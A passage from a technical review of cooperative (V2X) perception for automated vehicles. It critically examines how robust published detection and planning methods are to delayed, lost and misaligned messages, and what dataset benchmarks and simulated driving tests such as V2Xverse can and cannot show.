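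Most of the evidence on cooperation also comes from simulated streets. The camera tests on DAIR-V2X do little to fill this gap because the detectors hardly work on that dataset even with clean images. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, V2X-ViT reaches an AP of 5.8 and the single vehicle 1.7. The single-vehicle AP is so low that NegC can barely rise above 100. Even if bad partners reduced AP to zero, NegC would be only 100/(100 − 1.66) × 100, or 101.7, whereas the same failure on OPV2V would give 155. A value close to 100 on DAIR-V2X therefore does not mean that degraded partners are harmless.

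*RCP-Bench* also assumes that all partners are in the same condition. On the road, one car may have a dirty lens while the roadside unit and two other cars have clear views. The harm might then be smaller, because three good sources outweigh the bad one. But a test in which every partner has the same fault cannot measure whether the ego vehicle would recognize the dirty lens and ignore only that car's data.

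## Dataset tests with late, lost and misaligned messages

A partner whose sensors work perfectly can still mislead the ego vehicle if its data arrive late, never arrive or come with a wrong position. Researchers measure this effect with the same kind of stored dataset, but they disturb the messages instead of the images.

### Three standard tests

To test delay, software combines the ego vehicle's current frame with an older frame from each partner. At ten frames a second, each frame further back adds 100 milliseconds of delay. The labels are still those for the current frame, so a moving car counts as detected only if the network places it at its current position.

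To test pose errors, software adds a random error to each partner's position and heading. The errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, and papers state the standard deviations for position and heading, for example "0.6 m/0.6°". The position error applies to each axis separately, so the average displacement is larger than the stated standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the average displacement is 1.25 metres, and about 5% of displacements exceed 2.4 metres.

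To test packet loss, software discards each packet with a fixed probability, whatever happened to the packet before it.

The tests for late, lost and misaligned messages all simplify real conditions. If the software draws a new pose error for every frame, the errors average out over time, unlike the slowly drifting offset that Sun and colleagues found in real messages. Loss tests don't fully reflect real radio losses, which often come in long runs. Testers also tend to set the delay by hand, although larger messages take longer to send.

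### Aligning what partners send

Objects that both the ego vehicle and a partner detect can reveal a pose error, and CoAlign, a common baseline in this research, relies on this. According to *Assemble the Puzzle* (Wang, Waqar and colleagues, 2025), partners send bounding boxes along with their features, and the ego vehicle uses the boxes only to correct the relative poses.

The correction needs enough shared objects, and they have to be far apart. Suppose the boxes from both vehicles have a sideways error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Even with perfect poses, the sideways offset between the two boxes for one object then has a standard deviation of 0.42 metres. Averaging over nine shared objects reduces this to 0.14 metres. Heading is harder to estimate. With only two shared objects 20 metres apart, the same box errors produce a heading error of about 1.7°, which is larger than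 many of the errors the method is meant to correct. With the objects 60 metres apart, the heading error is about 0.6°.

*Assemble the Puzzle* proposes JigsawComm, a method that aligns maps instead of boxes. Each vehicle divides its surroundings into a grid and broadcasts a map that estimates, for each cell, how much its data would add to what others send. The map peaks where there are road users. The ego vehicle shifts and rotates a partner's map in small steps until the peaks best match those of its own map, then applies the same correction to the partner's data.

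The test used V2X-Real, a dataset of real recordings with two cars and two roadside units per scene. The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The ego vehicle alone reaches 52.3.

| Method | No added noise | 0.2 m/0.2° | 0.6 m/0.6° | 1 m/1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JigsawComm, no pose correction | 66.2 | 65.1 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| JigsawComm, with pose correction | 65.7 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| CoAlign | 63.4 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 61.4 |

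JigsawComm scores well below the lone vehicle without the correction, but the added noise has no visible effect at this threshold when the correction is used. JigsawComm leads CoAlign by 4.3 points at the strongest noise, though it already leads by 2.3 points with no added noise. At a threshold of 0.7, the correction lowers the score by 2.3 points when the recorded poses are unaltered, so it is worth using only when a partner's pose is doubtful.

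The test is milder than it looks because roadside units kept their exact poses and only one of the ego car's three partners was displaced. The search also starts with shifts of up to 3 metres and turns of up to 3°, three times the largest standard deviation tested, but it would miss a car whose satellite position is 5 metres off.

Papers disagree on whether position or heading errors matter more. In *Assemble the Puzzle*, an uncorrected position error of 1 metre lowers AP at a threshold of 0.7 by 32.6 points, and a heading error of 1° lowers it by 17.7. Tang and colleagues found that heading errors matter more for their network CoST on the simulated V2XSet dataset. Both results are plausible. A heading error of 1° displaces an object by 1 metre only at a distance of 57 metres, so position errors matter more for nearby traffic. The angular noise in the CoST test also tilted the vehicles forwards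 and sideways, which may explain its larger effect there.

### Compensating for motion

Even when poses are correct, a car may have moved since the partner detected it. CoST keeps one fused feature grid from the past and treats it as an extra partner with a known delay. Old and current data then go through the same fusion step, and the network learns where to sample each grid, using the sender's speed and delay. The stored grid also saves bandwidth, since partners mainly need to send what has changed.

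Tang and colleagues tested CoST with delays of up to 500 milliseconds on V2V4Real, which contains real recordings from two cars. They report an AP of 66.0 at a threshold of 0.7 with a delay of 100 milliseconds. This cannot be right, because in their main results CoST reaches only 44.0 at that threshold without any delay. The figure probably belongs to a threshold of 0.5, at which CoST reaches 71.0 without delay and a lone vehicle reaches 41.6. If so, a delay of 100 milliseconds lowers CoST's AP by about 5 points, to roughly that of the best earlier network under ideal conditions (66.2).

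CoST outperformed the other networks at every delay tested. Its supplement describes a network that was first trained under ideal conditions and then exposed to random delays of up to 500 milliseconds, which may have prepared it for the test.

In a more realistic test, the delay depends on the size of the message. CooperScene, a dataset with three cars and one roadside unit, includes measurements of how much data the vehicles' radios carried. *Assemble the Puzzle* replayed messages over these measured links and over a constant link of 1.6 megabits per second. The values are AP at a threshold of 0.5, and a vehicle working alone reaches 40.7.

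| Method | Data per vehicle and frame | Ideal link | Constant link | Measured link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | 4,506 KB | 70.7 | 41.0 | 45.0 |
| CoSDH | 178 KB | 76.3 | 59.7 | 54.8 |
| CoBEVFlow | 171 KB | 72.7 | 66.6 | 57.9 |
| InfoCom | 7.2 KB | 58.3 | 58.3 | 55.2 |
| JigsawComm | 2.07 KB | 79.8 | 79.8 | 74.5 |

CoSDH and CoBEVFlow are the most useful pair to compare, because their messages are almost the same size and take about 0.9 seconds to cross the constant link. CoBEVFlow estimates each object's motion from successive boxes and shifts the late features accordingly. On this link it loses 6.1 points, compared with 16.6 for CoSDH. Some of this difference may come from training, since CoBEVFlow was also trained on delayed messages. CoBEVFlow loses 14.8 points on the measured link, where throughput averages only about 0.7 megabits per second and often drops lower, and its motion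 estimates cannot correct messages that never arrive.

V2X-ViT's dense feature grid takes about 22 seconds to send over the constant link, and the traffic has changed completely by the time it arrives. V2X-ViT does slightly better on the measured link, even though that link is worse, because most of its messages never arrive and the ego vehicle falls back on its own sensors. A test with the same hand-set delay for every method would not reveal either effect.

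### Keeping an object list beside the features

Feature fusion is precise when the shared data are aligned, but a displaced feature grid corrupts the ego vehicle's own features. A displaced bounding box is still a complete detection, and software can still move it. Several recent designs therefore send both feature grids and boxes.

*CoRA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a network with two branches. In the feature branch, the ego vehicle finds cells where its confidence is low and requests each one only from the most confident partner. In the object branch, partners send their detection results, and a small network compares these with the ego vehicle's own results, estimates how far each cell is displaced and moves it back. The software then merges the boxes from both branches and removes duplicates.

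The table shows AP at a threshold of 0.7 on the simulated OPV2V dataset and the real DAIR-V2X dataset, with exact poses and with noise of 0.6 m/0.6°. (DAIR-V2X already contains some real pose error.)

| Method | OPV2V, no added noise | OPV2V, noise | DAIR-V2X, no added noise | DAIR-V2X, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 68.5 | 68.5 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| V2X-ViT | 81.2 | 42.7 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
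| CoAlign | 83.8 | 48.5 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| MRCNet | 76.7 | 61.1 | 53.9 | 47.8 |
| CoRA | 86.6 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 58.0 |

CoRA has the highest AP among the cooperative networks in every column, but with noise on OPV2V it scores 3 points lower than a vehicle driving alone. At a threshold of 0.5, it stays ahead of the lone vehicle, 84.5 to 80.8. On DAIR-V2X with noise, it leads CoAlign by only half a point.

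The paper's abstract reports a gain of about 19% "under extreme scenarios", but the matching figure in its results, 19.0 points, is the gain over a single vehicle on DAIR-V2X without added noise. The text also credits the object branch with 14 points under noise of 0.4 m/0.4°, but that is the gap between the complete system and a single vehicle. Adding the object branch to the feature branch raises AP from 53.7 to 58.6, so it contributes about 5 points. Without added noise, it brings no measurable gain but does no harm, which is appropriate for a backup.

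Delay is a bigger problem for CoRA. On OPV2V with noise of 0.6 m/0.6° and a threshold of 0.5, its AP falls from 84.3 to 78.3 with 100 milliseconds of delay and to 50.9 with 300. Chen and colleagues describe this as far superior resilience, and CoRA does beat the four other networks in the test. But a vehicle working alone scores 80.8, which is higher than all five networks at either delay.

JigsawComm sends a short list of finished boxes with each map, which adds about 0.2 kilobytes. Most of its tolerance to packet loss comes from this list. With 30% of feature packets missing, AP at a threshold of 0.5 falls by 0.6 points on both V2X-Real and CooperScene, but the test assumes that the maps and box lists always arrive. Without box lists, the same loss lowers AP by 2.8 points on V2X-Real and 9.7 on CooperScene. Box lists alone reach 64.0 on V2X-Real, so losing all the features in this test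 would lower AP by not much more than 2 points.

Other designs try to fill in missing data. CoST takes missing features from its memory of earlier frames. *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) presents SCORPION, which reconstructs lost packets as if they were blacked-out patches of an image. With 80% of the data lost, it beats the second-best method by 3 to 8 points on three datasets. It also leads by more than 2 to 5 points when loss, pose errors and timing errors occur together, a combination that few papers test. These margins do not show whether, under such conditions, SCORPION still outperforms a vehicle working alone.

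### An audit of three benchmarks

Developers usually test their own methods and choose the dataset, object classes and range. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, examined how much these choices matter. They ran one family of networks, with V2X-ViT's fusion method, on one simulated dataset (V2X-Sim) and two real ones (DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real).

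On V2X-Sim, full cooperation reaches an AP of 94.8 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 88.4 for the ego vehicle alone. Removing only the roadside unit lowers AP by 0.1 points. The simulator places so many vehicles on the road that together they see almost everything. Areas that only the roadside unit can see make up about a quarter of the monitored area but just 5.8% of the area that road users occupy. The unit helps more at a distance, adding 1.2 points beyond 30 metres.

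Pose noise lowers accuracy by several points. The accuracy of a network trained with such noise falls from about 90 to 85 as the noise's standard deviation rises to 0.6 metres. The accuracy of a variant that realigns each vehicle's features with those of the roadside unit falls from 91 to 82 at 1 metre. At every noise level with results for both, the variant is only about one point better.

This seems to clash with JigsawComm, whose pose correction recovers almost 20 points on V2X-Real. Training may explain much of the difference. Both networks in the audit had learned to cope with pose noise, while JigsawComm had not trained with added noise, so correcting its poses could recover more. Another possible explanation, from Zhao and colleagues, is that the simulated roadside unit has an exact pose and the network already uses it as an anchor. They left the decisive experiment, in which the roadside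 unit also has a wrong pose, for future work. They also note that the correction was their own diagnostic tool, so a different kind of remedy might recover more.

They then added random noise to one partner's features, three times as strong as the features' own variation. AP fell by 0.7 points, to 94.1. Discarding that partner gave an AP of 93.9, so even a perfect trust gate, a filter that discards suspicious partners, would not have improved AP. The audit did not test any attacks designed to deceive the detector.

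### Real recordings and the choice of frames

Cooperation helps more on real data. On DAIR-V2X, the roadside unit raises AP for cars from 68.5 to 75.6, a gain of 7.1 points. For V2X-Real, the audit cites the dataset creators' figure, a gain of 14.6 points, from 21.2 to 35.8, averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and trucks. Zhao and colleagues retrained the cooperative network and reached 40.3, but they did not evaluate the lone vehicle under the same official rules, so they did not measure the gain themselves.

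Their first attempt on V2X-Real gained only 1.6 points. It merged all classes into one and ignored objects beyond 76.8 metres, instead of using the official range of 100 metres. Merging the classes lets results for the many easily detected vehicles mask those for pedestrians, and the shorter range removes objects that only a partner can see. But this attempt also used a network trained on only part of the data, so the difference between 1.6 and 14.6 points does not measure the effect of the evaluation rules alone.

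The choice of frames had an even stronger effect. Zhao and colleagues tested whether roadside units help most when no other connected vehicle is near. On the validation split, the part of the dataset normally used for tuning, they appeared to. The unit added 3.4 points in the 123 frames without a partner vehicle, 17 times the 0.2 points it added in the 185 frames with at least one.

The ratio is sensitive to small errors because its denominator is only 0.2. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 14 to 23. The two groups of frames also came from entirely separate scenes with different traffic. In frames without a partner vehicle, 37% of objects were more than 50 metres away, compared with 11% in the others.

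In the test split, which covers more scenes, the unit raised the score by 5.9 points in frames without a partner vehicle and 1.8 points in frames with one, a ratio of 3.3. In the only scene with frames of both kinds, the gains were 4.0 and 2.3 points, a ratio of 1.7. If the gains are instead expressed as percentages of the score without the unit, the ratio is higher in that scene (2.1) than over the whole test split (1.7). This is because frames without a partner vehicle start from about twice the score of the others over the whole split, which shrinks their percentage gain, but start slightly lower in the single scene.

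The audit's results contradict its conclusion that no reading of the test split exceeds a factor of four. For the fully trained network, the gains are 3.8 and 0.5 points, a ratio of 7.6, and only the ratio of percentage gains (3.9) stays below four. The results still do not support the seventeen-fold advantage, but how much of an advantage remains is unclear. All these values come from the unofficial rules, and the single-scene comparison has fewer than 80 frames in each group.

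The splits also differ in how often the ego vehicle has a partner to cooperate with. In 27% of the 717 validation frames, it has no partner within 70 metres, and only 43% have a roadside unit in range. In the test split, 7 of 1,253 frames have no partner. Part of this difference may come from the counting, because the two counts come from different runs and Zhao and colleagues did not record the range for the test count. Where they could compare, the score was 38.5 with one partner and 41.3 with two or more.

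Traffic in the near future will resemble the validation split more than the test split. The audit cites a large road corridor where about 6% of vehicles are connected. If ten vehicles are in range and each has a 6% chance of being connected, the ego vehicle has no partner vehicle 54% of the time. A buyer can learn little about how a method performs in those conditions if it was tested almost entirely on frames with partners.

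### Why one corrupted partner cost so little

The loss in the audit was only 0.7 points because the views of the remaining uncorrupted partners outweighed the corrupted one. *RCP-Bench* degraded every partner at once, and darkening their cameras cut V2X-ViT's AP from 58.6 to 33.0.

The shared cause makes this worse. If a network simply averages the features of the ego vehicle and four partners, random noise of strength 3 in one partner leaves noise of 0.6 in the average. Independent noise of that strength in all four partners partly cancels out, leaving 1.2. But if darkness shifts the features of all four by 3 in the same direction, nothing cancels and the average shifts by 2.4. Real networks weight their inputs, but there is no obvious reason they would give less weight to four partners whose features agree.

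The sensors also differ. The audit used lidar in dense simulated traffic, where the ego vehicle scores 88.4 on its own and depends little on messages from others. *RCP-Bench* used cameras, and a vehicle on its own scores 35.7.

A single bad partner can also do harm. In the pose test on V2X-Real, one displaced car among three partners lowered the uncorrected JigsawComm's score by 20 points. A displaced partner sends sharp, high-confidence detections in the wrong place, whereas random noise in a feature grid rarely looks like a vehicle.

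### Which numbers can be compared

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same network on the same dataset. On DAIR-V2X at a threshold of 0.7, V2X-ViT is 7.8 points better than a lone vehicle in the *CoRA* paper but 2.7 points worse in Tang and colleagues' results. On V2X-Real at a threshold of 0.5, the lone vehicle scores 52.3 in *Assemble the Puzzle* and 21.2 under the official rules for three classes.

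The same kind of disturbance can also cause very different losses on different datasets, so a claim that CoAlign is robust or fragile should name the test. At a threshold of 0.7, CoAlign loses 35 points with pose noise of 0.6 m/0.6° on OPV2V, but only 2 with noise of 1 m/1° on V2X-Real, where the roadside units kept their exact poses.

Comparisons within one table are safer because the networks share data, labels and rules, but small differences between networks may still be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues trained the same network twice with different random starting values and got scores of 40.3 and 39.0, so CoRA's half-point lead over CoAlign on DAIR-V2X could disappear in a second training run. Variation between training runs does not affect JigsawComm's loss of 0.6 points in the same way, because that test ran one trained network with and without packet loss.

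For a rough comparison across papers, one can express the loss as a share of what cooperation had gained:

share of gain lost = (clean cooperative AP − disturbed AP) / (clean cooperative AP − AP alone)

A value above 100% means the vehicle would do better alone. The values below are calculated from published AP at a threshold of 0.5, although that threshold is an assumption for CoST's delayed result.

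| Test | Alone | Clean | Disturbed | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, V2X-Sim, one partner with noisy features | 88.4 | 94.8 | 94.1 | 11% |
| CoST, V2V4Real, 100 ms delay | 41.6 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 17% |
| CoRA, OPV2V, 0.6 m/0.6° | 80.8 | 93.4 | 84.5 | 70% |
| JigsawComm without pose correction, V2X-Real, 1 m/1° | 52.3 | 66.2 | 46.0 | 145% |

The shares cannot be used to rank the methods, because the disturbances differ in kind and strength. They also depend on the detector chosen for the lone vehicle, and they become unstable when cooperation adds only a few points even without disturbances.

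## Driving tests in simulation

Whether a lost or misplaced bounding box leads to a collision depends on where the object is, what information the vehicle already has about it and when the vehicle has to brake. Closed-loop tests include these effects because the vehicle drives based on its own detections.

### When a detection error matters

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 20 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². Suppose it fails to detect a pedestrian for half a second. If the failure begins when she is 60 metres ahead, the car detects her at 53 metres and can stop in time. If it begins at 22 metres, the car detects her at 15 metres and hits her at 28 km/h. On a dataset with ten frames a second, both failures count as five missed bounding boxes.

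Many missed detections never affect braking because the planner does not need the missed object, such as a parked car on the far side of the road. Tracking helps only with people the vehicle has already detected, so the first detection of the woman behind the truck matters most.

Researchers first studied this problem on single vehicles, using planner-centred metrics that score a detector by how much its errors change the planned path. By 2023 they were also testing whether attacks that fool a detector make the vehicle break traffic rules. Cooperative driving adds the question of whether shared data change the plan at all. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), the test suite MDrive measures the gains from sharing perception separately from the gains in planning. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that tests on recordings cannot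 capture the main benefit of V2X, such as braking in time for a hidden pedestrian, because this benefit appears only when the vehicle interacts with traffic.

### V2Xverse and the driving score

*Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced V2Xverse, a platform for such tests built on the driving simulator CARLA. It places roadside units along the ego vehicle's route and can add latency and pose errors to their data. To make the traffic difficult, traffic lights are off, some pedestrians ignore the rules, and people and cyclists appear from behind vehicles and buildings. The original test has 67 routes averaging 412 metres.

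Its main result is the driving score, which comes from CARLA's public leaderboard:

driving score = percentage of route completed × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

Each p is a penalty factor below 1 for one type of infraction, such as hitting a vehicle, and n is how often that infraction happened. If the factor for hitting a vehicle is 0.6, a car that finishes its route with one such collision scores 60, the same as a car that stops for no reason after 60% of the route without a collision.

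This trade-off affected the comparison in *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026), which ran several published systems on 85 combinations of route and scenario in V2Xverse. TCP, which drives without any partner, had a driving score of 66.7, although it got blocked or ran out of time on 41 of the 85. CoDriving, the cooperative system that Liu and colleagues published with the platform, completed 96% of its routes on average but collided far more often and scored 59.1. Studies should therefore report collision rates beside the driving score, although a collision is not always a perception failure. In 19 of 31 collisions with other road users, the ego vehicle in *CoSel* was stationary or was hit from behind.

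### Better detection without better driving

Liu and colleagues put several fusion methods into the same driving system and measured both detection and driving performance. The table shows results with lidar. AP is calculated at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and collisions are per kilometre.

| Method | AP, vehicles | AP, pedestrians | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with pedestrians | Driving score |
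|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 84 | 24 | 1.71 | 2.99 | 33.8 |
| Late fusion | 86 | 27 | 1.30 | 2.07 | 52.4 |
| F-Cooper | 82 | 33 | 1.70 | 2.59 | 44.0 |
| V2X-ViT | 91 | 12 | 4.05 | 2.61 | 39.4 |
| CoDriving | 91 | 35 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 77.2 |

V2X-ViT and CoDriving detect vehicles equally well, but V2X-ViT hits them almost nine times as often. It also hits more vehicles than the car without cooperation, which is worse at detecting them. Speed may be part of the reason, since V2X-ViT had the highest average speed of all the systems tested. For pedestrians, V2X-ViT has half the AP of the car without cooperation but slightly fewer collisions.

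The accuracy of the planned path is also a poor guide to the driving score. In a test on recordings, CoDriving's planned path was on average 0.619 metres from the expert driver's, compared with 0.636 metres without cooperation. Cooperation reduced this error by less than 3% but more than doubled the driving score. Most of a recording is ordinary driving, so the few moments in which a hidden pedestrian matters hardly change the average.

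The size of the advantage is uncertain. When Li, Que and colleagues ran the released versions of the same systems, CoDriving scored 59.1 with cooperation and 55.8 without, a lead of about 3 points compared with the published 43. V2X-ViT (52.0) and F-Cooper (50.8) scored below the car without cooperation, while late fusion reached 63.2. The two tests used different sets of routes, and Li, Que and colleagues ran each system only once, so the reruns do not refute the original result, but driving scores, like AP, are not comparable between papers.

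### Six ways in which cooperation can go wrong

Guo and colleagues wanted to know which perception errors precede driving violations. Their misleading and miscorrected errors, each with three kinds of wrong result, give six types:

| Cooperative result | Misleading: the ego vehicle alone was right | Miscorrected: the ego vehicle alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object (IoU of 0 with every predicted box) | Cooperation removes a detected pedestrian | Nobody's data reveal the hidden pedestrian |
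| Misplaced object (IoU above 0 but not above 0.5) | Cooperation shifts a correct box | The box stays inaccurate |
| Object that does not exist | Cooperation adds a ghost | The ego vehicle's own ghost remains |

A misplaced box around a small object can count as two other errors, a missed object and a false detection, because it may no longer overlap the true box. This happens, for example, when a 0.6-metre pedestrian box is 0.6 metres off.

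In most of the tests on stored data, miscorrected errors outnumbered misleading ones, so cooperation failed to help more often than it did harm. The same was true in the driving tests. In the last ten seconds of runs with a violation, V2X-ViT made an average of 95 miscorrected misses and 2 misleading ones, counting an object again in each frame where it was missed.

### Four systems under delay and pose error

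For the driving test, Guo and colleagues connected four perception systems to the same kind of automated driving software in V2Xverse: early fusion, late fusion, and the feature-fusion networks F-Cooper and V2X-ViT. The baseline was a vehicle that did not cooperate with others. The cooperating vehicles received data from roadside units, and a new unit appeared 12 metres ahead every five seconds.

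Of the platform's 32 default routes in one simulated town, they kept only those the software drove without a violation when given perfect perception. A collision on one of these routes can then more plausibly be blamed on perception. They also made the score stricter by counting only the part of the route before the first violation, so a collision lowers both factors in the formula.

They then repeated the routes with two disturbances. In one, messages arrived 500 to 1000 milliseconds late. In the other, the partner's position was off by up to 0.6 metres along each axis and its heading by up to 0.6°. The table gives driving scores and, in brackets, the number of routes with a collision, calculated from the published percentages.

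| System | Undisturbed | Late messages | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 (5) | 72.9 (6) | 64.2 (8) |
| Late fusion | 78.9 (5) | 71.2 (7) | 74.3 (6) |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 (6) | 71.2 (6) | 62.5 (8) |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 (5) | 65.1 (8) | 77.2 (5) |
| Single vehicle | 69.1 (7) | unaffected | unaffected |

Without disturbances, every cooperative system outscores the single vehicle. V2X-ViT scores highest, but with late messages it drops to 65.1, four points below the single vehicle. With pose errors, F-Cooper and early fusion fall below the single vehicle. Only late fusion stays ahead of it under both disturbances.

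Guo and colleagues show how two of the collisions happened. In one, a car approaches an intersection from the side. When messages arrive on time, the ego vehicle detects the car and slows down, but when they arrive late, it misses the car, keeps its speed and hits it. In the other, a hidden pedestrian crosses the road. The ego vehicle detects her, but it misjudges her position because of a pose error and brakes too late.

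The delays in this test are long enough for a car at 15 m/s to travel 7.5 to 15 metres, so its old box no longer overlaps with its true position. The results therefore give little information about delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues tested delays of up to 600 milliseconds and also found that driving got worse as the delay grew. CoDriving drove better than the lone vehicle at every delay, while the other fusion methods fell to about the lone vehicle's level.

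### What 19 routes can show

Every collision rate that Guo and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/19. For example, 26.3% is 5/19 and 42.1% is 8/19. This implies that 19 of the 32 routes passed the filter, although the paper does not give the number. A disturbance therefore increases the number of routes with a collision by at most three for any system.

Three routes are too few to rule out chance. Even if the disturbance caused a collision on three routes and prevented none, an exact test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.25. At least six routes would have to change, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Across the four systems, collisions rose from 21 in 76 runs without disturbance to 27 in 76 with each of the two disturbances, but the runs share the same 19 routes, so they are not 76 independent trials.

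The driving scores carry more information than a simple count, but they vary a lot from route to route. Li, Que and colleagues estimate the effect of switching off the roadside data in their own system from 85 pairs of runs, with a confidence interval of about 7.6 points either side. If scores varied as much in the test by Guo and colleagues, which has 19 pairs, that margin would grow to about 16 points. V2X-ViT's loss of 15.9 points from late messages would be about equal to the margin, and its four-point deficit against the single vehicle would be much smaller than it.

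Guo and colleagues write that they repeated their experiments to make sure the results were reproducible, but they do not report how much the scores varied between repetitions. The reported collision rates are multiples of 1/19, which averages over several runs normally would not be.

A drawback of the filter is that it removes routes on which the planner fails even with perfect perception, where a small detection error might have done the most damage. The filter also helps explain why V2X-ViT scores 81.0 here, but 52.0 in the reruns by Li, Que and colleagues and 39.4 in the original V2Xverse results. The test can show that late or misplaced data can turn a safe run into a collision, but not how often this would happen on a road.

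### Which errors precede a violation

A run can be free of violations despite many errors. V2X-ViT made an average of 64 miscorrected misses in the last ten seconds of undisturbed runs without a violation, compared with 95 in runs with a violation. Across the four systems, AP was 15.4% lower in runs with a violation.

Guo and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the effects of the six error types. This method estimates how the odds of a violation change with each additional error of one type, with the numbers of the other types held constant. The odds are the probability that a violation happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio of 1.137 means that each additional error multiplies the odds by 1.137. For example, if the probability of a violation is 30%, the odds are 0.43, and one more error raises them to 0.49, which is a probability of about 33%.

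These are the associations with a p-value below 0.05:

| Condition | Error type | Odds ratio per error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Misplaced object, miscorrected | 1.019 | 0.047 |
| Late messages | Misplaced object, misleading | 1.137 | 0.024 |
| Late messages | Missed object, miscorrected | 1.015 | 0.023 |
| Late messages | Ghost, miscorrected | 1.037 | 0.016 |
| Pose error | Misplaced object, misleading | 1.169 | 0.014 |

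Guo and colleagues conclude that correct boxes shifted by cooperation contribute most to violations under both disturbances. This is plausible because the planner acts on a confident box and brakes for the wrong place. But each odds ratio applies to a single error, and some types of error are much more common than others. With late messages, V2X-ViT's runs with a violation had 4.4 more misleading misplaced boxes than its other runs, which multiplies the odds by 1.137^4.4, or 1.8. They also had 59 more miscorrected misses, which multiplies the odds by 1.015^59, or 2.4. The misses account for more of the difference for V2X-ViT and late fusion, while the misplaced boxes account for more of it for early fusion and F-Cooper.

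The regression also cannot show that the errors caused the violations. The last ten seconds before a crash are often spent in dense traffic, while the last ten seconds of a successful run are spent approaching the destination, where there may be few objects to misplace. Failing to finish the route also counted as a violation, and a car stuck in one place accumulates the same detection error in every frame.

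Some of the associations may also be due to chance. Testing six error types under three conditions makes 18 tests, and about one would have a p-value below 0.05 even if no error type mattered. Five did, so they are unlikely to all be due to chance. However, none would pass the strictest common correction for 18 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0028. The collision in which a misplaced pedestrian led to late braking is easier to interpret than any of these ratios, because the same scene ended safely without the pose error.

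### Planners that use V2X data directly

In the systems described so far, cooperation improves the perception results, which the planner then uses. Newer designs give the partners' data directly to the planner, so that it can learn when to use them. *Defer to Plan* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with neural features from roadside units and reports a driving score of 79.7 in V2Xverse without disturbances, compared with the published 77.2 for CoDriving.

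Their robustness tests, however, use only recordings. With pose noise of 0.6, the average error of the new planner's path rises by 4.0%, and CoDriving's by 5.5%. Liu and colleagues tested CoDriving with similar noise while it was driving, and report that it still scored 47% more than the car without cooperation. That works out to a score of about 50, down from 77. A 5.5% increase in path error can therefore accompany the loss of more than a third of the driving score, so the new planner's 4.0% is no evidence that it would drive safely with the same noise.

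*OmniV2X* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that takes standard messages as input instead of features. A roadside unit sends up to 16 detected objects with their position, size, heading, speed and class. The planner converts each object into a token, a short list of numbers that the network can process, and places these tokens beside those from the ego vehicle's front camera without merging the two sets into a common grid. It then starts from random movements and refines them step by step into a path, using both sets of tokens. The network learned to drive from a large collection of single-vehicle recordings and then needed only a small amount of cooperative data. The messages use about 1.4 kilobytes per second.

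On recordings from real intersections, the planned path was on average 0.86 metres from the one that the human driver took, compared with 1.49 metres for the best earlier cooperative method. Peng and colleagues then disturbed the input:

- **Late messages.** With 500 milliseconds of delay the error was 0.853 metres, the same as without delay.
- **Missing and misplaced objects.** It was 0.869 metres with 30% of the objects missing and a detection error of 0.5 metres.
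- **Wrong ego pose.** The error changed little as long as the noise stayed below 1 metre and 0.1 radians.

An angle of 0.1 radians (5.7°) moves an object 50 metres away by 5 metres. A shift that large would almost certainly affect a planner that relied on the object, so *OmniV2X* probably makes little use of the messages in these recordings. V2X reduces the path error by only 5.6% on average and by 11.9% on a subset of difficult scenes. The whole benefit works out to about 5 centimetres. The missing and misplaced objects add 1.6 centimetres to the path error, which is a negligible share of the total but about a third of the benefit from cooperation.

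The recordings also limit what a planner can gain from V2X. The human drivers reacted only to what they could see. If a planner brakes early for a pedestrian whom only the roadside unit has detected, its path differs from the recorded one and its error rises. Peng and colleagues name the imitation of human drivers as the main limitation of their results and plan closed-loop tests.

*OmniV2X* was also tested on a real vehicle in a parking lot. When a pedestrian appeared from behind another vehicle, the car slowed down in advance and avoided hard braking. The V2X messages in this trial were virtual, with a simulated delay of 100 milliseconds, and the accompanying dataset had only 228 test samples. The trial shows that the planner can run on a vehicle and respond to such a message, but it did not test a real roadside detector, a radio link or a faulty message.

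### Why planners may not learn to use their partners

Li, Que and colleagues suggest that the benefit is small because the expert rarely brakes for something that the ego vehicle cannot see. A planner that learns by imitation needs such examples to learn what a partner's data are for. They looked for these examples in training data that they collected with V2Xverse's own scripts. A road user caused the expert to brake on 7,158 occasions, and the ego vehicle could see that road user in 97.7% of them. None of the lasting cases had a cause that was ahead of the car and visible only to a roadside unit.

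CoDriving, which feeds roadside features to a learned planner, had a collision in 19 of 72 short scenarios, most of which included a pedestrian. When all pedestrians were erased from the ego vehicle's camera images and lidar data, so that only the roadside unit could detect them, it had collisions in 32, although the roadside data were as good as before.

Their own system, CoSel, keeps the partners' data out of the planner. The planner uses the ego vehicle's cameras to propose many combinations of path and speed, and marks its favourite. A separate network predicts how all road users will move, including those that only a partner has detected. A fixed rule then estimates how likely each proposal is to be safe:

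P(safe) = product over all objects i of [ (1 − eᵢ) + eᵢ × sᵢ ]

Here eᵢ is the probability that object i exists, and sᵢ is the probability that the proposal avoids the object if it exists. The car keeps the planner's preferred proposal if P(safe) is at least 0.7. Otherwise, it normally takes the most similar proposal that meets this threshold.

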